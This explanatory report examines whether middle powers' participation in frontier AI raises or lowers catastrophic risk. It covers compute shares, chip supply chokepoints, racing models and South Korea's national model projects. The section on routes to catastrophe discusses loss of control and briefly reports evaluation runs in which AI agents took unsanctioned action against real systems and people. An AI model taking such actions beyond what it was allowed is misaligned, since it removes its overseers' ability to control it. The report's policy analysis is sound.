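# Middle powers in frontier AI, and whether their participation raises or lowers catastrophic risk

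## Background: middle powers, frontier AI and four forms of participation

In debates about AI, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect how advanced AI is built or governed. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable systems, but European, Japanese and South Korean firms make machines and parts that those companies need, Gulf states are building data centres, and British officials test models trained by foreign companies. Several of these states also want models of their own. People disagree about whether this activity makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely, partly because they use the same words for different things.

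### Which countries count

International relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out, and writers on AI use different definitions. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, names the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, but leaves the list open. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* counts the Gulf states and India as middle powers. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses the G20 minus the US and China as a shorthand. That includes Brazil and also Russia, which is on none of the other lists, but excludes Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab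 Emirates (UAE).

Schwab and colleagues define middle powers by their position in the AI industry. These countries host no frontier developer, but their markets, regional influence or laws give them some control over how companies deploy AI. The twenty jurisdictions they study include Brazil, India, Taiwan, the UAE, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general models, though smaller ones. This definition works well for a survey of laws but badly for asking whether middle powers should build frontier models, because a country that succeeded would no longer count as a middle power. The broader definition, based on a country's weight, avoids this problem but groups together countries as different as the Netherlands and the UAE.

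### Models, compute and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights through training. They first collect and clean a mass of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. In post-training, they refine the model with smaller datasets, human ratings, or problems whose answers a computer can check. Running the finished model, called inference, also uses chips, and now uses more than it used to because recent systems work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

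Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company or institute that trains them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems need, and also the number of arithmetic operations performed. Some lawmakers define frontier AI by training compute rather than capability. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion), which Schwab and colleagues use to decide that Mistral and Cohere fall short. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses capability alone. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations more easily than they can judge capability. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time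 of use, so the number of training operations is now a weaker guide to what a model can do.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate. A rich state could afford that, or it could copy an existing system more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation requires someone else's stronger model, it does not advance the frontier.

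Many labs keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't watch for abuse or cut off users once the files are out. Chinese companies publish open-weight models close to the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that this weakens the commercial case for another country to spend heavily on reproducing such a model.

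### Four routes to catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or an irreversible seizure of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) groups the routes to such harm into four categories. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards disaster as the likely outcome of the present course, but people who are much less pessimistic can use the same categories.

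Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Training shapes what a system does on the examples it meets, but gives developers no reliable way to confirm what the system will pursue in other situations. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. There have been small-scale precursors, though none amounts to a permanent loss of control. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

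A capable AI model can be misused even if it does what its user asks. It could provide the missing skill to someone who already wants to release a pathogen or bring down a power grid, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have unsupervised access.

States could go to war if one government believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on everyone else. The first government might then decide that sabotaging a data centre, or attacking outright, was better than waiting.

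The remaining route is a seizure of power by a few, using AI that works exactly as they wish. These controllers might be a government, a company or, as the Astralis Foundation warns, a small group of individuals whom nobody else could check.

A policy can make one of these routes less likely and another more likely. Barnett and Scher rate a single American national project as low-risk for misuse, because few people would hold the technology, but high-risk for loss of control, war and a bad permanent regime. They rate light regulation of private companies as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for the other two. Both favour an international halt, and readers may disagree with their ratings, but the trade-off itself is hard to deny. More labs in more countries would plausibly make it harder for one actor to dominate the rest, but easier for a dangerous model to leak.

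Nobody has a good estimate of the overall danger. The World Internet Conference says the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are insufficiently understood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports a 12% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 from dangerous capabilities, 12% from weapons and cyberattacks, and 11% from centralised power, even if governments and organisations take pragmatic precautions. The experts also gave environmental harm 12%, which suggests that they count outcomes much less severe than human extinction or permanent disempowerment as catastrophic.

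### Racing

Racing means developing AI faster, or less carefully, than one would without rivals. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models racing as a choice that two countries make at the same time. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from risk reduction. The country that finishes first gets the larger payoff, but a system built in haste carries more risk.

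To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of 6. A country that accelerates alone always wins, but whenever the winner has accelerated, expected harm lowers each country's payoff by 3. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps baseline pace | B accelerates |
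|---|---|---|
| **A keeps baseline pace** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A accelerates** | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If B accelerates, A gets 3 by accelerating and −1 by holding back. So A accelerates whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

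If the expected harm rises from 3 to 5, accelerating alone yields only 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But if B is already accelerating, A still does better by joining in (1 against −3). Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are now both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on whether they trust each other. Verification, meaning technical or other checks that a party is keeping an agreement, is valuable here in a way it was not with the first set of numbers, where each country would have cheated even on a partner it trusted completely.

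*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar switch in a richer model. It also finds a further switch, beyond which losing control would do enough harm that a state does better to pause even while its rival races. The results depend on values that the modellers assume and nobody has measured. The modellers also identify the country that is behind as the one with the most reason to cut corners, and a middle power that entered the race would start from behind. But both models contain only two countries. Roussel and colleagues justify this by the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves open the effect of a third competitor.

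### Four forms of participation

Building means training frontier models at home, or trying to. South Korea is currently attempting this through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, in which domestic consortia compete for public support. Brookings judges that Korean models do not yet match the best American and Chinese ones. "Sovereign AI" is a broader term for any state programme to own or control models, data or compute in the national interest. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four versions of it, only some of which involve building a model: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

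Hosting means providing the land, power and buildings for compute, often for foreign companies. The UAE is doing this with Stargate UAE, a very large data centre. Chatham House notes that the UAE depends on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI for it.

Supplying means selling a chokepoint input, which few suppliers can make and others cannot quickly replace. One example is the lithography machines that European firms make to print the circuits on advanced chips.

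The fourth form of participation includes evaluating, regulating and mediating. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests described above.

These activities are likely to affect risk differently. A successful builder adds a competitor to the table above. A host may add none, but it changes where chips and model weights are located, which courts have jurisdiction over them and who might steal them. A supplier speeds up its customers, and could slow them by refusing to sell. An evaluator produces information, which helps only if somebody acts on it. Schwab and colleagues find that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample has the power to act on what it finds. Governments also combine these forms. Japan's Noetra project is building models for robots and industry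 on a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it is both a builder and a customer, and is exposed to American jurisdiction.

The Astralis Foundation holds that AI development is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. This claim is so broad that it could be true of countries that evaluate AI systems but not of those that build them.

### Compared with what?

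A claim that participation raises or lowers risk depends on a comparison with what would happen otherwise, which often goes unstated. For a single model, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this comparison marginal risk, the extent to which releasing the model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a state, the equivalent is the probability of catastrophe if it takes up a given form of participation, minus the probability if it does whatever it would otherwise have done.

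The effect of a data centre in Abu Dhabi on the pace of frontier AI depends on whether chips or electricity is the scarce input. If chips are scarce, the ones installed there would otherwise have run somewhere else, perhaps in Texas. The world's total compute stays about the same, but its location and the legal authority over it change. If electricity is scarce, which Chatham House thinks plausible by 2030 even for the United States, Gulf power brings into use chips that would have had to wait, and the frontier may move faster.

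The alternatives to building a national model include buying access to American models, running Chinese open-weight models, and spending the money on using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue for the last of these in *The Race Worth Winning*. They think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI for use in government and the economy. Compared with any of these alternatives, a national model that is less capable than those anyone can already download probably adds little danger of misuse, but one that reached the frontier could add more.

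A state left out of AI may not stay passive. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht worries that middle powers without their own strategy would be open to "help" from America's adversaries. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the opposite choice, allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if that superpower reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a ruinous war on the way, and even then the ally has given up its autonomy.

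No one can compare a world in which middle powers take part in frontier AI with one in which they do not, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Measurements of chips, factories and models go out of date within months, and they do not show how a country would use what it has. There are few country cases to study, and more has been announced than built. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user. This proved that access can end overnight, but one episode cannot establish how governments will respond over years. Safety institutes, laws and summits produce documented commitments, but it is hard to tell what companies would have done without them.

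Formal models give exact answers, but those answers depend on assumed payoffs. Wargames and experiments only simulate the pressure of real decisions, and surveys collect opinions about events with no precedent. Strategic arguments, including the proposals for a coalition to restrain the great powers, can be valid and still rest on an untestable premise about American or Chinese behaviour. Nuclear history offers real decisions with real stakes, but nuclear weapons, unlike AI models, cannot be copied by downloading a file.

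## Measurements: who holds the compute, the chip supply chain and the models

### Where the chips are and who owns them

If Microsoft installs Nvidia chips in Norway and rents them to OpenAI, the chips are in Norway while their owner and user are both American. Norway can tax the data centre, inspect it and even cut its power, but hosting the chips doesn't give Norway a model. Published figures for "national compute" differ mainly because some are based on where the chips are and others on who owns them.

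The best figures for location come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so analysts can follow them from there to the countries that import them. The research group Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of China's own production to work out where chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* put 72% of the computing power in the United States and about 10% in China as of October 2026, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives the United States 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026.

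Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by starting from chipmakers' reported revenue and allocating the chips to buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 71% is close to the 72% only by coincidence, because the ownership figure omits other American owners, such as SpaceX, and includes chips that the five companies keep abroad. American companies therefore own some of the 18% that sits outside the United States and China, but the ownership data don't record location, so subtracting one figure from the other won't show how much.

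China's share of compute also depends on the unit. It is about 18% by number of chips, according to 何, but Chinese chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future, uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at about 11% by power consumption and only 5% by computing capacity. The ownership data exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including the middle estimate would raise the 5% to about 7%. Some of the smuggling seems to pass through Malaysia, a middle power. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

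The numbers for middle powers are rougher. Europe 2031 assumes that Europe has about 5% of world compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025, and that countries outside Europe, the United States and China will reach about 11% by the end of the decade. The second figure is based on announced data centres, many of which may never open. Europe 2031 also assumes that chips are the scarce input, because chip plants already produce close to their maximum. It therefore expects that hosting more compute in Europe would leave the world total about the same.

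A country also has to keep buying chips to maintain its share of compute. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a purchase equal to 1% of this year's new supply would equal 0.4% of next year's.

### The chip supply chain

Middle powers matter much more in making AI chips than in owning them. A Taiwanese factory prints the circuits with a Dutch machine, using wafers and chemicals that often come from Japan. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of memory, usually from South Korea. The strength of each chokepoint depends on how long it would take to replace the supplier. Market share is a poor proxy for replacement time, and estimates of replacement time are mostly informed guesses based on past cases.

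The Dutch position is the strongest. Factories print circuits by projecting patterned light onto a coated silicon wafer, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, as Chatham House notes. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. A rival would already know that the method works, which ASML did not at first, but it would have to build its own network of specialised suppliers. About a decade seems a fair guess for how long a rival would need to catch up.

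ASML can't expand quickly. Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031, and names lithography as the main reason growth in compute will slow. The Dutch government doesn't have sole control over these machines. Brookings points out that American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms make with American technology.

Chip fabrication is nearly as concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all of the computing power behind leading models comes through a single foundry in Taiwan. That foundry, TSMC, makes chips to other companies' designs. It announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024, so TSMC needs about four and a half years to add one site in a new country, even with its own methods and engineers. Another company would first have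 to match TSMC's manufacturing process, and one new factory would replace only part of any output lost in Taiwan.

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor to feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two of the three main makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. China is a good test of how hard this memory is to replace, because it has the money, engineers and motive to try. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. This forecast implies that Chinese memory makers need more than two years to fill the gap. South Korea has less leverage over American buyers than over Chinese ones, because the United States has Micron.

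Japan's strength in the chip supply chain is spread over wafers, light-sensitive coatings, other chemicals and production equipment, and none of its products is as dominant as the EUV machine. A single national market share would hide large differences between these products. In July 2019 Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking chemicals that South Korean firms were buying from it. The Korean firms kept their factories running with stockpiles and other suppliers, and developed some domestic substitutes. Some materials can therefore be replaced within months or a few years. But Japan restricted those exports without banning them, and the Korean firms could still buy from Japanese companies' plants abroad, so a complete cut-off by all Japanese suppliers would be harder to withstand.

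British chip designs are the weakest case of the five. The Cambridge company Arm licenses designs for central processors, which work alongside AI chips in many data centres and in Nvidia's own systems. Arm doesn't design the Nvidia processors that do most of the AI computation. Intel and AMD sell central processors based on a different design, and RISC-V is a free alternative. A customer that lost access to new Arm designs might need a few years to redesign hardware and adapt software, but could keep using its existing chips in the meantime.

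A company's headquarters may be a poor guide to who controls it. The Japanese investor SoftBank, for example, owns most of Arm. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record, for each country, where firms have their headquarters and where production happens. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine positions, but only one activity takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam's companies are linked to one position, while four are on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link alone establishes government control.

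The countries that supply machines and memory also depend on American processors, models and cloud services, so a supplier that cut off American customers would have a lot to lose. Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that holding a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, especially if progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives, in which case it could keep Washington from cutting a country off. Some proposals go further and would use chokepoints to force restraint on the great powers. For now, though, these suppliers are mostly helping their customers build more compute.

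### Pax Silica

The United States has tried to organise these suppliers through Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure AI supply chains, from critical minerals and semiconductors to data centres and models. One motive is China's control of raw materials. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from there.

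Brookings counts 24 signatories. Japan and South Korea joined before the EU, which signed in late June 2026 after France initially opposed taking part. Kazakhstan has signed, although it also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members.

The US government seems to object to that overlap. On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed a broader American statement on AI in June. According to the draft, signing Pax Silica is a commitment that a country cannot combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters couldn't determine whether the department would send the letter, and the department declined to comment.

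The draft never mentions China, and Brookings worries that its wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. A draft is weak evidence of policy, but if Washington adopted that reading, many suppliers of AI hardware would find it harder to coordinate on anything without American approval, including a shared model or a shared safety condition on exports. Pax Silica can still be useful to its members, for example as protection against Chinese pressure over minerals.

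### How far the models trail

The United States and China account for nearly all the compute that has gone into frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Other countries fare better when models are counted instead. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to South Korea's science ministry, as cited by Brookings. But a notable model may be well short of the frontier, so this count is weak evidence of the gap in capability.

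*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched that score. The lag is the number of days since then, so it grows by one every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

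On 3 December 2026 the leading proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Raschka reports no current score for a French, Canadian, South Korean or Japanese model. But Kimi led all open-weight models, so any open-weight model from a middle power scored no higher than 337 and trailed by at least 93 days. The real lag may be much longer, and this minimum doesn't apply to models with private weights. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026, so the rough size of the minimum doesn't depend on Raschka's choice of index.

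All of these lags refer to public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lags are longer.

Kimi is already available, so a middle power that published its best open-weight model now would probably add little to the risk of misuse. The exception would be a model unusually good in a field such as biology, because an overall index would not show that strength.

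Ergo's position also shows that chip ownership is an unreliable guide to model quality. Amazon is one of the world's five largest owners of AI compute, but its open-weight model is about three months behind a Chinese company's. Amazon rents out much of its compute, including to Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Amazon's internal lab uses far less than Google's or Meta's.

### What a training run takes

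To see what California's threshold of 10^26 operations means in practice, take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of an Nvidia H100 in a common training format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

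Dividing 10^26 by this gives 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 50,000 chips, the same run takes about 58 days. The table also includes smaller and larger runs and a cluster of 27,500 chips, the number planned for Japan's Noetra project.

| Training operations | 10,000 chips | 27,500 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 29 days | 11 days | 6 days |
| 10^26 | 289 days | 105 days | 58 days |
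| 10^27 | 2,894 days | 1,052 days | 579 days |

Noetra plans to use Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, which are much faster than the chip assumed here, so its runs would take less time than estimated. A rich middle power that can get the chips could therefore complete a 10^26 run.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how labs might measure progress in order to slow it down. It reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including the training that follows pre-training, and that many took considerably less. Outsiders had assumed for years that the best models needed far more, and some of these models had pushed the frontier forward. The exceptions may include the largest, Mythos and Fable, which a commenter thought had probably used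 more, in reply to a LessWrong post that highlighted the figure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company has recommended a lower legal threshold of 10^25 operations since June. In the example above, 10,000 chips reach that threshold in a month. backslashN saw the news as bad because many plans for international agreements rely on monitoring the few clusters large enough to train a dangerous model. If much smaller clusters are enough, more countries could train such a model and inspectors would have more sites to monitor.

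### Why a newcomer would still struggle

A country with 50,000 chips would also need research knowledge to build a model like Claude. Anthropic could use so little compute because it already knew what to do with it. Researchers gain that knowledge by testing designs, data mixtures and training methods in smaller runs. Most of these experiments fail, and the final run uses what worked. A newcomer who copied the size of the final run but relied on published methods would get a worse model.

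The experiments take far more compute than the run in the example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025, with about half used for research and training and half for serving users. On the assumptions above, the research and training half could finish a 10^26 run in under four days. OpenAI's largest runs may well be bigger than that, so the comparison is rough, but most of the research capacity evidently goes to something other than one final run of this size.

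Anthropic's spending figures support the same conclusion. The example run costs about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about thirty times as much, $4.1 billion, on compute for research and training in 2025. Anthropic spent another $2.7 billion on serving users and about $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures come from press reports and from projections made shortly before the year ended. Better figures may follow, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute.

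Customers pay for an AI lab's next round of research. A national lab that let only ministries use its model would save the cost of serving the public, but it would need a treasury willing to put in billions every year. The model would also do little for the wider economy, and helping the economy is one of the reasons governments give for wanting a model.

Talent is harder to measure. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI, so small countries can educate or attract them. But few countries have a group of people who have run experiments at the scale of the leading labs, because only a few companies have done so. A foreign company can also buy the lab that employs such a group without moving it abroad, as Google did in 2014 when it bought London's DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now regards that sale as a major strategic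 loss for Britain.

Pooling resources would ease middle powers' shortage of compute more than their other shortages. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025, while about 18% of the compute acquired since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. These figures suggest that those countries together host at least as much compute as OpenAI uses, but it is spread over dozens of countries, American companies own part of it, and much of it is already serving paying customers.

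China's companies are the best evidence that these barriers aren't absolute. Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also have far less compute, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. Following closely seems to cost much less than leading, partly because a follower can learn from published methods and from the outputs of stronger models. A middle power with enough chips and a few hundred very good researchers might also be able to follow closely, but to take the lead it would have to pay for the failed experiments itself.

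## Country cases: South Korea and Japan

South Korea's government wants a Korean model that can keep up with the leading models, and since 2025 it has run a contest to decide who should build it. Japan has put public money into models for robots and into a new chip factory. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank has also become one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Both countries were already important suppliers to the AI industry.

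### The Korean contest

In June 2025, South Korea's science ministry launched a national project to develop AI foundation models, which are general models that others adapt to particular uses. It wanted a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry chose five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to lend them processors and drop teams in rounds until two remained. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) describes how the government came to doubt this design.

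The first round ended in January 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and a group of 49 specialist users for 25. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. NC AI was eliminated because of its benchmark results. Naver Cloud's scores were good enough, but the ministry disqualified it because its model wasn't sovereign.

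Under the ministry's criteria, as reported by DigitalToday, teams could use open-source designs and tools, but they had to begin training with newly initialised weights, which contain nothing learned by another model. They also had to credit their sources, obey licences, and be able to develop and run the model in any situation without outside control. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver's vision encoder, which turns images into a form a language model can process, came from a Chinese model, as did the encoder's weights.

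The test mainly checks where a model's weights come from and hardly covers the hardware the model depends on. The state lends every team Nvidia chips, whose export Washington can restrict, but nobody can take back an open component that Naver has already downloaded. A better argument for the rule is that a borrowed component may have flaws or hidden behaviour that its user can't detect. The rule also makes teams gain experience with the whole training process, which most newcomers lack. If it works, South Korea will have more people who can examine a foreign model properly and more who can build a powerful one.

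The start-up Motif Technologies took the vacant place for the second round, which ended in August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other skills.

| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
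| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry eliminated the team with the best model by this measure. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). But the index counted for only 25 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about four. Scores from experts and users counted for 60, and the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application. Motif objected, but in October the ministry was still planning the last round with the other three teams.

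Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests, so the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, to check. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). The Motif decision therefore looks like a real choice of usefulness over capability. This would be an odd choice if the government's aim were to reach the frontier, but it is a sensible way to get AI into offices and hospitals.

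The state's help was also modest by frontier standards. 안 quotes a ministry estimate of 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team to rent Nvidia B200 processors for six months. At roughly $7 per chip-hour, that would rent about 1,000 processors for each team. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 in the same number format. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier training example, 1,000 of them would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in six months. A team that used all of this on one training run would reach about a seventh of California's threshold for frontier AI. The teams may also have chips of their own, in which case they could train with more compute than this.

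### A second project, after Mythos

After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, Korean officials concluded that the contest was too small. Ryu said the government and domestic companies both believed global competition had entered a completely different phase. Kim and Han (2026) reported in *Government* that by July the ministry wanted to concentrate on "Mythos"-level AI. The ministry would not confirm reports of a 5 trillion won plan funded by unexpected tax revenue from the chip industry.

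*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes the resulting plan. The government proposed investing 4.7 trillion won in a separate frontier project, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion for training data. It would take equity in return, possibly through a special company that brings together the best Korean developers, and participating companies would have to match the public money. The project should start in March 2027. The original contest will continue, with two finalists due in February, but will shift towards models for particular industries.

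The money was to come from a new Future Response Fund, according to Financial News' *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (2026). On 2 December the National Assembly approved the fund but cut its planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, as 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The frontier project may therefore get less than proposed.

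Ten thousand Rubin chips would still be a large step up. If each is about four times as fast as an H100, the cluster could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in around ten weeks. The contest's public chips could not do that in half a year. But the cluster would have only about a fortieth of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025, so a Korean team could make a few serious attempts a year, with little capacity left for experiments.

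Korean critics disagree about what went wrong. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the world had changed, noting that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports two other objections. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the contest was also originally meant to produce a frontier model, and wants the government to say what the new one is for and how long it will take. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the country needs both models, since companies and ministries would choose the stronger one once it existed. Choi's objection seems the most serious, because a project that starts in March 2027 with a target set in October 2026 will miss at least five months of progress before it trains anything.

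Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon presents the contest as a way to spread AI through industry and the public sector, and the frontier project as a response to cybersecurity threats and unsolved scientific problems. He also fears that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could grow much wider. The government's three-year plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and its areas of work include culture and defence.

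Giving the public ordinary access to AI would cost much less than the frontier project. The 2027 budget proposal includes 250 billion won for "AI for Everyone", a service that would offer the public chatbots and agents built on Korean models. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) quotes an official who expects the service to support ten million users a day on about 2,000 rented B200 chips. The Rubin chips alone would cost about fifteen times the service's proposed budget. South Korea wouldn't need the frontier project if its only goal were to guarantee Koreans a usable domestic assistant.

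### Nvidia chips in, memory out

At the end of October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its processors. Up to 50,000 would go to the state, about 50,000 each to Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 to Naver. The science ministry adopted the total as a national target in December, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025).

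A purchase plan doesn't show how many chips are running. The state's known allocations are much smaller, with about 3,000 chips for the contest's three teams in the second half of 2026 and the 10,000 Rubins not due until 2027. Even full delivery would not give South Korea a frontier cluster, because most of the chips belong to separate companies that want them for factories, cars and cloud services. But it would give the government more chips to requisition or pool in an emergency.

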